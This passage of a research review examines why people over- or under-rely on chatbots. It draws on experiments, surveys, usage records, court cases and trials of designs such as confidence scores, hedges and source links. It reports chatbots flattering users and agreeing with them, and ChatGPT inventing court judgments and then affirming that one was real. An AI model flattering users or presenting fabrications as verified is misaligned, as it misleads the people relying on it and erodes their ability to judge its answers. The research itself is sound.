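It is harder to say how much of this came from the flattery, because the experiment had no neutral chatbot. The agreeing one may have seemed trustworthy mainly by comparison with one that told people they had behaved badly. The researchers had found that people often read "neutral" replies as approval, so a neutral version is hard to design. But some participants may have been right to distrust the critical chatbot, since condemning everyone is no better calibrated than approving of everyone.

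People do sometimes notice flattery and dislike it. Sun and Wang had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot, for about six minutes on average. It either kept to a balanced view or shifted towards the participant's opinion, in either a neutral or a praising tone. Participants then rated how authentic it seemed, from 1 to 7:

| | Kept a balanced view | Shifted towards the user's opinion |
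|---|---|---|
| Neutral tone | 3.71 | 4.09 |
| Praising tone | 4.03 | 3.55 |

Agreement made the neutral chatbot seem more authentic and the praising one less so. People may accept agreement alone as sincere but become suspicious when praise comes with it. If so, a chatbot that agrees in a matter-of-fact tone is the most likely to gain unjustified trust.

The evidence for this is fairly weak. The reversal between the two rows was statistically significant, but neither difference would be clear on its own, judging by the margins of error. Praise also worked in the opposite direction by strengthening the feeling of social contact, which went with higher trust. Sun and Wang found no overall change in people's views on self-driving cars.

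People may keep relying on a chatbot even after they notice its flattery. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), 16 members of a group that couldn't see the correct answers used a sycophantic model for all three parts of a task and followed its responses. Yet 15 of the 16 said the responses were neither reliable nor accurate, and 12 said this was because the model tended to agree with them. This is a very small sample, though.

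### Seeming human

Anthropomorphism means attributing human qualities, such as understanding or care, to something that isn't human. It is easily prompted. In a classic experiment by Heider and Simmel, cited by Freire and colleagues, people watched a short animation of moving triangles and circles and described a scene of pursuit, conflict and fear. Language is a much stronger prompt, since until recently nearly all extended, sensible conversation came from people.

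Freire and colleagues compare the ELIZA effect to seeing a face in a cloud and call it linguistic pareidolia. They also cite the philosophers Cappelen and Dever, who argue that the impression of talking to someone soon fades with ELIZA but persists with modern chatbots. A better chatbot could therefore strengthen the effect, whether or not it understands anything.

But people can see a mind in something without trusting it. To find out whether a human manner affects trust, researchers have to vary the manner while keeping the advice the same, as Cheng and colleagues did in another of their experiments. They asked 804 people to imagine being in a dispute and read a chatbot's verdict on it. The verdict either approved or disapproved of their behaviour, and was written either in a machine-like style or in the tone of a close friend.

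The chatbot's approval raised people's ratings of how right they were by about two points out of seven, but its friendly, human tone made no significant difference to those ratings or to how willing people were to make amends. The tone also had no clear effect of its own on any measure of trust, on the rated quality of the response or on whether people would use the chatbot again. Approval increased the chatbot's perceived integrity less when the tone was friendly, which fits Sun and Wang's idea that friendliness and agreement together can seem insincere.

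In a further experiment with 801 people, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that the verdict came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Both groups saw the same AI-written texts. Participants who thought the source was human trusted it more, rated the response more highly and were more willing to ask again. But approval changed participants' views of the dispute by about the same amount whether they thought it came from a person or an AI. So a human-like manner might raise trust in a chatbot without making people more influenced by what it tells them.

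Participants read a single reply about an imaginary dispute, so these results don't rule out stronger effects in long conversations, or with a chatbot that has a name, a voice and a record of earlier chats.

### Why the usual signs of knowledge mislead

Fluency, detail and relevance are rough signs that a person knows the subject. Someone who doesn't know how blood pressure tablets interact with painkillers will usually hesitate, stay vague or change the subject. But a language model can write a fluent, detailed and relevant reply even when it is wrong. Sundar makes a similar point about tailoring in McVerry's article, describing a chatbot's replies as "hyper-specific to your particular question".

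Bayes' rule shows how this leads people astray. If a fluent answer is more common among right answers than wrong ones, hearing one should raise the odds that the answer is right:

odds after = odds before × (chance of fluency if right ÷ chance of fluency if wrong)

Suppose that people answer fluently 90% of the time when they are right and 30% of the time when they are wrong. A fluent answer is then three times as likely when the speaker is right, so a listener who began with even odds should be 75% sure the answer is right after hearing it fluently given. If a chatbot is fluent 99% of the time whether it is right or wrong, its fluency should not change the listener's confidence.

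If a chatbot is right 80% of the time, the odds that an answer is correct are 4 to 1. A user who judges its fluency as she would a person's will multiply those odds by 3, to 12 to 1, and be about 92% sure of every fluent answer, including the wrong ones. She is too confident on average, and fluency doesn't help her pick out errors. These numbers are made up, but the result resembles what Steyvers and colleagues found with longer explanations, which raised confidence without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones.

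Agreement works similarly. A frank friend's support is evidence that someone is right if she sides with him more often when he is right than when he is wrong. A chatbot's support is much weaker evidence if it would have sided with him anyway. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment on supposed sources, approval had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective. This explanation predicts that result, since support from an impartial adviser should count for more.

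People also judge what others know from the little they have seen. Someone whose friend is strict about grammar, for example, will probably expect her to write good sentences too. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people*, which gives this example, argues that people form beliefs about language models in a similar way. Generalizing this way is often reasonable with a person, whose skills tend to go together. With a chatbot, it can lead to what Lee and See call poor specificity, as when someone who has seen the chatbot clearly explain tax rules assumes that it can also work out her tax bill.

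This explanation doesn't cover everything. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero matched their texts for length and structure, yet people found false claims most credible when they appeared on a forum, perhaps because forum users seem to speak from experience. Warmth is a poor sign of knowledge even among people, so if it raises agreement, that may be because disagreeing with someone friendly feels rude.

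### When conversation helps

A user can ask a chatbot where a claim came from, point out a contradiction or rephrase the question, none of which is possible with a static page. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who sent the chatbot more messages answered more questions correctly overall. The chatbot could search the web when they messaged it, which gave it a chance to correct its first answer. However, careful people may both send more messages and answer more questions correctly. Participants also sent no messages on most questions.

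Conversation can also correct false beliefs. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) describes a month-long study in which 67 people judged whether news items were real or fake, then discussed them with an AI. The discussions improved their accuracy by 21% on average while the AI was helping. But by the fourth week, their accuracy on new items without the AI had fallen by 15.3%. They may have stopped practising the skill, although tiredness or harder items could also explain the drop.

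The effects of conversation may also change as people get used to chatbots. Liao and Sundar's participants sent a single question, and Sun and Wang's chatted for a few minutes. After many conversations, a chatty manner might impress people less, or a familiar chatbot might start to seem like a friend.

The little evidence available doesn't suggest that experience alone makes people more careful. In Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero's study, people who often used language models found the false claims in the ChatGPT format about as credible as other people did. In Yazan and colleagues' study, the more often people used chatbots, the more they trusted them. Frequent users also tended to know more about AI, and people who knew more about AI got more answers right when the chatbot was wrong. Frequent use could therefore make people more trusting while also teaching some of them what to look out for.

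## Surveys, usage records and court cases on chatbot reliance

Surveys and usage records cover far more of people's ordinary chatbot use than experiments do, but they rarely measure whether the chatbots' answers were right.

### What people say about trust

Many Americans use chatbots, but few expect AI to benefit society. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults, in which 49% used chatbots and 24% used them daily. Yet 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and only 16% expected a positive one. Adults under 30 were more pessimistic than older adults, although younger people use chatbots more.

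These answers are consistent because a question about the future of society measures something different from trust in a particular AI answer. For example, someone can worry that AI will take her job and still trust its recipe for soup.

Questions about health information come closer. The polling organisation Pew asked about it in two surveys, which Pew Research Center's *Users of social media and AI chatbots for health information* (2026) and Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, describe. The first surveyed 5,111 adults in October 2025 and the second 3,488 in June 2026. People who used chatbots for health rated them as follows:

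| What Pew asked about | Date | Extremely or very | Not too or not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| How accurate the information is | October 2025 | 18% | 23% |
| How helpful the information is | June 2026 | 47% | 5% |
| How comfortable they would be sharing personal health information | June 2026 | 29% | 26% |

The first two rows don't show that people find chatbots helpful without believing them, because the surveys covered different people, eight months apart, and defined health users differently. Pew Research Center (2026) words the June question as "how helpful is the health and medical information you get". An answer can be helpful without being fully accurate, for example if it suggests what to ask a doctor, and a wrong answer can seem helpful if it is reassuring.

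None of the rows measures calibration, because "very accurate" can mean different things to different people. To measure it, a survey would have to ask people how many of a chatbot's answers they expect to be right out of 100, and researchers would have to test the same chatbot on similar questions.

In the October survey, 45% of people who often used chatbots for health information called that information highly accurate, compared with 13% of those who used them sometimes or rarely. The overall figure was 18%, so only about one in six of the people rating chatbots can have been frequent users, and the figure mostly reflects the opinion of occasional users. Good experiences may have increased frequent users' trust, or people who already trusted chatbots may have used them more. People who caught a bad answer may also have stopped asking, leaving the satisfied ones among the frequent users.

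### Trust across countries and age groups

Opinions of chatbots differ more between countries than the chatbots themselves do. *AI Trust Report 2026*, from the commercial polling company Morning Consult, puts average net trust (the share who trust AI minus the share who don't) at about +50 points in Africa, South America and Asia. Almost all the distrust was in rich English-speaking countries. If chatbots work less well in some other languages, English speakers have more reason to trust them. National differences in trust therefore probably reflect news coverage, hopes for the economy and trust in companies as well as the quality of the answers.

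Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025 for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*. More than half of the 48,000 respondents were unwilling to trust AI, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. The survey doesn't cover reactions to later chatbots, and it asked about AI in general, which includes far more than chatbots.

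A Gallup survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries found that 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). Almost 40% of young Brazilians used AI daily, compared with 20% of young people in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom.

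Asking for advice doesn't show that someone followed it. A teenager might ask a chatbot how to reply to a friend, dislike the suggestion and write something else. Gallup also asked about the quality of AI companionship, and in most countries a medium rating was more common than a high or low one. These ratings don't measure trust in a chatbot's answers, because a person can value its company without relying on it for facts.

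Some people use chatbots to check whether news sources are reliable. Weekly use of generative AI across six countries rose from 18% to 34% between 2024 and 2025, according to Oxford's Reuters Institute, which studies journalism. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low* reports that common uses of chatbots for news across 45 markets include getting current news (35%) and checking the reliability of news sources (33%). Checking sources ranked especially high in places with little press freedom, such as Hong Kong and Turkey. People there may sensibly prefer a chatbot to a government-controlled newspaper, but they then need another way to check the chatbot's answers.

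### What people say about checking

Surveys suggest that many people often don't check AI output. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, cite the 47-country study as finding that 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying its accuracy. They also cite a survey by the consulting firm EY in which fewer than one in three users regularly verified what AI produced, with 27% doing so in Germany.

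The 66% is the share of employees who skip some checks, not the share of answers that go unchecked. Suppose 100 employees each use 50 answers, and 66 of the employees skip some checks. If each of the 66 skips one check, only about 1% of the answers go unchecked. If they skip every check, 66% do. Neither the share of people nor the share of answers distinguishes answers worth checking, such as a doubtful medical claim, from those that aren't, such as a list of names for a cat.

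According to Ryser and colleagues, more than half of the employees also said that relying too much on AI had led to mistakes at work. This is more worrying than unchecked answers alone, because an unchecked answer may still be correct. But people can report only the mistakes they noticed, and they may remember those better than the work that went well.

In the February survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 37% of chatbot users were extremely or very confident in their ability to use chatbots. That ability could include spotting errors, but the question didn't mention errors, and the survey didn't test whether confident users were better at spotting them.

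Relying on a chatbot can affect whether someone gets medical care. In Pew's June survey, 15% of all adults used chatbots to help decide whether to see a doctor. One in seven patients avoided a visit after using AI, according to DHInsights (2026). Some may have avoided an unnecessary trip, and others may have missed a treatable disease. Researchers would need to follow these patients' health afterwards to know how many were in each group.

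### How accurate the chatbots are

Whether a given level of trust is too high depends on the task and on what counts as an error. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters judged about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and major accuracy problems in 20%. Many of the other problems concerned sources, such as a missing or misleading attribution.

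A user who expected four in five answers to be free of major factual problems would therefore have been well calibrated, but too trusting if she also expected the sources to support the answers. In the BBC's part of the test, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in an earlier round to 37% roughly six months later.

People using a chatbot for health questions can be much less accurate than the chatbot on its own. In a 2026 trial published in *Nature Medicine*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Language models given the full descriptions directly named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 35% of cases, and did no better than people using their usual methods, such as a search engine.

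Part of the problem was that people left out important details when describing the case. They also sometimes under-relied on the model by not adopting its correct suggestions. A patient who reads that a chatbot does well on medical exams could therefore expect too much of her own conversation with it. The trial used GPT-4o and two other models that are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions when a description is incomplete.

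Turning on web search can improve a chatbot's accuracy on short factual questions more than switching models can. OpenAI's SimpleQA test uses questions chosen because earlier models tended to get them wrong. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o answered 38% of them correctly without web search, while a version with search answered 90% correctly. Both figures are old, but the difference still matters for users who don't know whether their chatbot has searched before answering.

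When a chatbot improves, a user's trust in it can become more or less accurate without changing. Suppose a user found in 2024 that a chatbot was right 60% of the time, and she still believes this. If the current version is right 95% of the time on the same questions, her estimate is now much too low. Another user who has always expected 95% was overconfident in 2024 but is now well calibrated. Surveys of trust can therefore be compared with tests of accuracy only if both cover the same chatbots, tasks and dates.

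### Confidence and thinking at work

The best-known survey on chatbots and thinking at work is *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), by Lee, Sarkar and colleagues at Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University. They asked 319 knowledge workers (people such as programmers and teachers, whose jobs mainly involve information) for examples of how they used generative AI. The workers gave 936 and reported whether they had thought critically in each. They reported less critical thinking when they were more confident that the AI could do the task, and more when they were more confident in their own ability.

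This pattern would be expected if confidence made people careless, but it has other possible explanations. People may be confident in AI on easy tasks, such as correcting spelling, which need little thought. The researchers could adjust for some differences between tasks, but probably not all. Examining an answer closely could also lower confidence by revealing a mistake. Finally, the workers described their own thinking from memory, and people who know a subject well may check an answer so easily that they don't count it as effort.

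The survey didn't record whether the AI's answers were right, so it couldn't show over-reliance even if confidence did reduce checking. People with good reason to be confident need to check less. A better study would tell some workers, chosen at random, that an AI is very reliable, give everyone the same mixture of right and wrong answers, and count how many errors each group caught.

### What usage records can add

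Usage records show what people do with chatbots without relying on their memory. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, used automated classifiers to sort a large sample of ChatGPT messages by purpose. About half asked for information or advice, and another 40% asked ChatGPT to produce something, such as an email or code. A user who can judge an email by reading it may be unable to judge a claim ChatGPT makes when giving advice.

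In a conversation log, a user who asks a chatbot about a tablet and then calls a pharmacist looks the same as one who takes the tablet at once. Long conversations aren't clear evidence of trust either, since someone may send ten messages out of interest or because the first nine answers were bad.

Recording the rest of the screen solves part of this problem. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, 77 people, mostly students, ranked survival items, summarised an article and planned a trip, with a GPT-4 chatbot on one side of the screen and the task on the other. The researchers planted plausible errors in the chatbot's replies and used a browser extension to record clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting. They then compared these actions with how many of the errors ended up in each person's work.

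People who let fewer errors through tended to read the task carefully before starting. They worked more independently after verifying a reply, and often edited text after pasting it. People who let more errors through often skipped the initial reading, copied whole sections and kept going back to the chatbot. Some of them hesitated over a wrong reply and asked a follow-up question, but eventually accepted it.

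This last pattern is a problem for one of the measures Ibrahim and colleagues proposed, whether people ask follow-up questions. A follow-up question shows that the user has doubts, but asking the same chatbot again isn't an independent check. A log would have to record whether the user looked somewhere else and what she did with the result.

The recordings don't show that copying causes people to miss errors. A person who is tired or bored may copy more and check less. The researchers also made reliance more likely by telling people to use the chatbot and setting time limits too short to finish without it. The patterns might still help identify users who need a warning, but a company that used them would also interrupt people who copied text because it was right.

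### How people respond to fabricated answers

Many people don't lose trust in a chatbot when they discover it has made something up. In an online survey with many open questions, Ryser and colleagues asked 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their experience with fabricated answers. Of the 187 who had used language models, about two thirds said they had encountered such answers. Trust hadn't changed for 49%, had fallen slightly for 20% and had fallen a lot for 31%.

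Unchanged trust can be sensible. Someone who expects one answer in ten to be wrong has no reason to change her mind when she finds that error rate. One participant had been "very skeptical from the beginning". For others, seeing an example of a fabricated answer in the survey itself caused some of the lost trust. One of them wrote that "every answer AI has ever given me" now made them feel insecure.

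Among those who had noticed fabricated answers, 58% said they recognized them by their poor quality, for example because an answer was inconsistent or obviously wrong. This suggests that people mostly catch obvious errors. They may miss a false statement that fits with everything around it, so their own count of errors is probably too low. Another 14% weren't sure whether they had encountered any fabricated answers. One wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected."

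About 11% of participants said they adjusted their trust to the situation. One participant trusted the chatbot completely when a mistake didn't matter, but "if it has to be correct, then it's more like 70-80%". People may say "trust" when they mean the decision to go ahead without checking. It makes sense for that decision to depend on the stakes, because an 80% chance of being right is good enough for choosing a film but not for choosing a dose of medicine. Taken literally as estimates of accuracy, the participant's figures are poorly calibrated, because a chatbot doesn't become less accurate when the user has more to lose.

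The participants were recruited through a university's channels, LinkedIn and email, and two thirds of them were women. Their comments help show how people reason about errors, but the percentages may not apply to chatbot users in general.

### Invented citations in court

Court cases provide unusually clear examples of over-reliance, since a cited judgment either exists or doesn't. In *Mata v. Avianca*, which a New York federal court decided in 2023, a passenger sued an airline over a knee injury. His lawyers filed a brief that cited several judgments ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and accepted its answer that it was. The airline's lawyers couldn't find the judgments, and the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty.

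Asking ChatGPT to confirm its own citation had the same flaw as the alarm on the Royal Majesty, which compared two positions that came from the same data. The lawyers skipped the step of finding each judgment in a legal database and reading it. Finding out whether a judgment exists costs $10 if it takes two minutes of a lawyer's time at $300 an hour. Given a $5,000 penalty, the check is worth making even if only one citation in 500 is invented. The harm to the client and to the lawyer's reputation strengthens the case for checking.

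Such cases have become common. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions dealing with AI-invented material, which listed more than 500 by November 2025. People representing themselves had filed many of the documents, and lawyers had filed most of the rest. Both groups failed to check the material, for partly different reasons. People without a lawyer may have no subscription to a legal database and may not know that chatbots invent cases. Lawyers have a professional duty to read what they cite, so being short of time is a weaker excuse.

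The count doesn't show how often people who use chatbots for legal work file invented citations. For example, 500 documents with invented citations would be one in 200 if people had written 100,000 documents with AI, but one in 20,000 if they had written ten million. Nobody has a reliable figure for the total, because people rarely have to say whether they used AI.

The number of known cases could also rise while people become more careful, because more people may be using chatbots for legal work, and judges and opposing lawyers now know to look for invented judgments. The database leaves out invented citations that nobody noticed, or that an opponent pointed out before the judge had to rule. To estimate a rate, researchers could take a random sample of court filings from each year, look up every citation in it, and ask the people who submitted the filings whether they used AI.

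Court is also one of the few places where someone else has a strong reason to check a chatbot's work. An opposing lawyer can benefit from finding a false citation, so the lawyer who relied on the chatbot may hear about the error within weeks. A person who uses the same chatbot to write to her landlord may never find out that the letter cites an invented law.

### People who rely too little

In the February survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 45% of people who didn't use chatbots gave distrust of the chatbots' accuracy as a major reason, and another 30% gave it as a minor one. Since 51% of adults didn't use chatbots, distrust was a major reason for about 23% of all adults.

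It is hard to say how many of these non-users are making a mistake, because non-use is under-reliance only if a chatbot would have given them a better result than their current method. A retired nurse who knows her own medicines may lose nothing, while someone who can't afford a lawyer may miss out on a useful first explanation of a contract. Distrust also may not be the deciding reason, because people could choose several reasons and 60% gave lack of interest as a major one.

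A single bad example can also lead people to consider abandoning a tool even for tasks it may do well. After seeing the fabricated answer in the survey by Ryser and colleagues, one participant who had used ChatGPT to summarise many texts wondered whether to stop using it altogether. Comparing a few of those summaries with the originals would have been a better response, because it would have shown whether ChatGPT was unreliable for summarising those texts.

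Other people use chatbots only for work they can judge. Another participant in the same survey had chatbots shorten or rearrange texts the participant had already written, then kept only the parts that seemed good. Such edits take little effort to check because the writer already knows what the text should say.

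## Trials of designs meant to reduce over-reliance

Trials need to measure how often people follow right advice as well as how often they follow wrong advice, because a design that led people to reject every answer would end over-reliance but make the chatbot useless. Most designs tested so far add something to an answer, such as a confidence score, an explanation or a source. Others make people do something before they can use the answer.

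### Confidence scores

A confidence score, such as "90%", is an estimate of how likely an answer is to be right. The user can accept answers with high scores and check the rest.

A tool's confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often replies with that score are right. To check this, developers give the tool questions with known answers and group its replies by score. Suppose 75 of 100 replies scored at 90% are right, and 55 of 100 scored at 60%. The gaps are 15 and 5 percentage points, so the average gap, called the expected calibration error, is 10 points. Developers can correct the scores by showing 75% instead of 90% and 55% instead of 60%, then testing the new scores on fresh questions.

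This correction improves calibration but not discrimination, since a tool that is right 80% of the time could simply put "80%" on every answer.

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five options each. Participants answered alone, then saw advice from a simulated AI labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The advice was right half the time. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after participants saw the advice when right advice was labelled high confidence and wrong advice low, but by only 2 points when these labels were reversed.

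Fregosi and colleagues call these two conditions calibrated and miscalibrated, but they apply the terms to single answers. A calibrated tool that is 90% confident is still wrong one time in ten, whereas in their "calibrated" condition, high confidence always meant that the advice was right. The 20-point gain is therefore closer to what a perfect error detector would produce than to the effect of ordinary calibrated scores. All participants also saw the same puzzles in the same order, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles.

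Participants seem to have taken the labels at face value. Only eight of the 15 high or low labels were appropriate (high for right advice or low for wrong advice), barely more than expected by chance. Yet people whose first answer was wrong mostly accepted right advice when it was labelled high-confidence and mostly rejected it when it was labelled low-confidence. A label that is too low can therefore cause under-reliance, just as one that is too high can cause over-reliance.

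### Worded uncertainty

A chatbot can also express doubt in words, and the wording strongly affects whether people rely on its answers. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 96% of answers that began "I am certain it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's", and none that began "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's".

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024) compared doubts in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") with impersonal ones ("It's not clear, but it seems…"). In the experiment, 404 people answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, using any resources they liked. Most saw answers adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in 2023, and four of the eight answers were right. Two groups saw a hedge on half of the answers, chosen at random. Another group had no AI and mostly searched the web.

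| What people saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answers without hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person hedges on half the answers | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| Impersonal hedges on half the answers | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |

First-person hedges helped more overall, but impersonal hedges had a larger effect on the answers they came with. When the AI was wrong, the impersonal hedge raised accuracy from 33% to 48%, while the first-person hedge raised it from 44% to 52%. When the AI was right, the impersonal hedge lowered accuracy from 95% to 83%, while the first-person hedge lowered it from 93% to 89%.

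The first-person group did better overall partly because its members were more careful even with wrong answers that expressed no uncertainty. Perhaps "I'm not sure" made people doubt the system as a whole, while "It's not clear" made them doubt only the answer it appeared in. In line with this, 21% of the first-person group blamed the uncertainty on the system's limitations, compared with 7% of the impersonal group. These breakdowns were exploratory, so the explanation needs a separate test.

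The labels in Fregosi and colleagues' newer experiment were also a kind of impersonal hedge, using Italian phrases meaning, for example, "the system is slightly confident". In that experiment, doubt led people to reject correct advice much more often, possibly because logic puzzles are hard to look up, so people who doubted the advice mostly fell back on their own first answer, which was often wrong. In the medical experiment, people could check the advice, and the first-person group reported searching the web for 34% of the hedged questions and 23% of the others. Expressing doubt is probably most useful when users can check a better source.

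### Explanations

People often take an explanation as a further reason to accept an answer, although in theory it lets them spot bad reasoning and reject the answer. In a 308-person experiment by Kim and colleagues, reported in *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models* (2025), explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, which reduced under-reliance but increased over-reliance. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review that covers the experiment, adds that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation was inconsistent. An explanation with a visible flaw can therefore expose an error, but many wrong explanations are fluent and consistent.

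Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that explanations often fail to reduce over-reliance because checking them takes about as much work as doing the task. To check an AI's explanation of its answer to a reading question, for example, someone may have to read the whole passage, and by then she could answer the question herself.

Their maze experiments support this. Some participants saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze, while others saw it as a list of directions ("left, up, right…"). Both contained the same information, but the list was harder to check. People followed fewer wrong answers with the highlighted path than with the list, and the list was no better than having no explanation.

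In a follow-up, the highlighted path turned blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version followed a wrong answer. This suggests that over-reliance can nearly disappear when people can check an answer at a glance, though with a group this small, up to about 18% of people might still follow at least one wrong answer.

Chatbot answers are seldom this easy to check. The researchers designed the maze explanations so that every wrong path visibly went through a wall. A chatbot can support a wrong answer with a made-up claim that looks just like a true one. The woman asking about her tablets might read that two drugs "use different pathways in the liver" and have no quick way to check whether they do.

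In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies with nearly 20,000 participants. They conclude that explanations may make a system more acceptable to users but often don't improve accuracy or reduce automation bias. Both very technical and very simple explanations can strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI. They recommend designs that encourage people to verify answers for themselves. This is compatible with the maze results, because people are more likely to check when checking takes less effort. The review left out conference papers, though, and interface researchers publish much of their work at conferences.

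### Cognitive forcing

Cognitive forcing makes people think before they see or accept a tool's answer. Doctors had already used similar techniques to avoid hasty diagnoses, and Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) adapted them to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They analysed results from 199 people who looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI correctly identified the ingredient to remove in 75% of the meals.

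The researchers tested three kinds of forcing. Some people had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion, some had to decide for themselves first, and some had to wait 30 seconds. For comparison, other people saw the suggestion at once, with an explanation and sometimes a confidence percentage. The percentage made no significant difference, and neither did the kind of forcing. These were the results for choosing which ingredient to remove:

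| | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Correct on all meals | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance but did not significantly change overall accuracy. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals. Judging from the figures, accuracy on the other three quarters fell from about 72% to 67%, apparently because people rejected more good suggestions along with the bad ones. When the researchers counted the whole decision, including the replacement ingredient, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which was not statistically significant.

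This experiment gives only modest support for the common claim that people dislike cognitive forcing. Asked whether they would like to use the system frequently, people gave an average rating of 3.62 out of 5 with forcing and 3.78 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They did find the forcing versions more complex. The clearest dislike came from people who enjoy effortful thinking, whose ratings fell from 3.75 to 3.44 with forcing, perhaps because they had been thinking anyway and found the extra step annoying.

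Buçinca and colleagues also worried that forcing would mainly help people who enjoy effortful thinking, and so widen the gap between them and everyone else. The evidence for this is mixed. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share who chose the right ingredient from 8% to 29% among people who enjoy such thinking, and from 9% to 26% among the rest. Only the first group improved significantly on the whole decision, but the researchers didn't report directly testing whether the two groups' improvements differed.

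### Disclaimers, highlighted words and unstated answers

A disclaimer costs almost nothing to add, and many chatbots show one. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared a disclaimer with two more elaborate designs in an experiment with 400 people. Participants answered two law school admission questions, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. They did the same with photographs of jars, estimating the number of chickpeas or jellybeans inside. The advice came in one of four forms:

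- **Plain advice**, with a recommended answer and an explanation.
- **A disclaimer** after the advice, reminding people to verify the information.
- **Highlighted words** that the model had been unsure about. Strong red marked words to which it had given less than about a 37% chance, and pink marked those below about 61%.
- **An unstated answer**, where the advice argued for an answer or set out a calculation but left the last step to the user.

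The table shows how often people changed their answers on the law school questions to match advice they had initially disagreed with.

| | Followed helpful advice | Followed unhelpful advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% |
| Unstated answer | 58% | 37% |

Highlighting words and leaving the answer unstated both significantly reduced over-reliance. People also seemed to follow helpful advice less often, though those drops could be due to chance. With the disclaimer, people followed helpful advice more often and unhelpful advice less often. Neither change was clear alone, but the ratio of the rate for helpful advice to the rate for unhelpful advice rose significantly, from about 1.2 to 1.6.

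This is weak evidence for disclaimers. Bo and colleagues tested the ratio for each of three designs, once on the law school questions and once for each of three ways of scoring the jar estimates. Of these 12 comparisons, only this one was significant. If the comparisons were independent, at least one would look significant by chance nearly half the time. The instructions also told participants not to consult outside sources, so they couldn't do what the disclaimer recommended. Final accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups.

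Leaving the answer unstated made people less likely to use advice about the jars, even when it was good. When the advice stated the answer, 91% moved at least slightly towards a helpful estimate, compared with 67% when they had to finish the calculation themselves. The share who moved towards an unhelpful estimate fell from 85% to 57%. People also spent much longer on the advice when they had to finish the calculation.

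Highlighting has a different weakness, since it reflects the probability the model gave each word, which can differ from the probability that the sentence is true. A model may split its probability between "large" and "big" in a true sentence, yet give every word in a false sentence a high probability. People who saw the highlights rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful, but didn't become significantly better at choosing when to follow it.

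Bo and colleagues asked everyone to answer first, which is itself a form of cognitive forcing, so the experiment measures what each design adds for people who have already thought about the question.

The benefits may also fade as people stop noticing a message they see every day. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) surveyed 96 papers on attempts to calibrate trust. All of the studies took place online or in laboratories, and none followed people using a system in ordinary life. Even within one short session, the small warning icon in Liao and Sundar's experiment didn't reduce trust.

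### Source links

Links to sources let users check a chatbot's answer against something it didn't write. *PaperTrail* (2026), which presents a tool for tracing the evidence behind answers to scholarly questions, reports that Kim and colleagues found sources reduced over-reliance when the model was wrong and supported reliance when it was right. Explanations worked less well because they increased reliance on both right and wrong answers.

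But many people don't open the links. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, people clicked a link on about a third of the questions, yet on about two thirds they said they had based their answer on their own reading of the linked sources. Some may have read only the titles. One participant said that if a link's title matched the AI's answer, "then I assumed it was the right answer". A link can therefore make an unchecked answer look checked, which is a particular problem because chatbots often cite sources that don't support their answers.

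Checking everything would also take too long. Yazan and colleagues cite research that found claims worth checking in almost 90% of the statements in information-seeking conversations. If an answer contains ten such claims and each takes a minute to verify, the user may do better to start with the sources. A link saves more effort if it opens at the relevant sentence, for the same reason that the highlighted path worked better than written directions in the maze.

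### The net effect on accuracy

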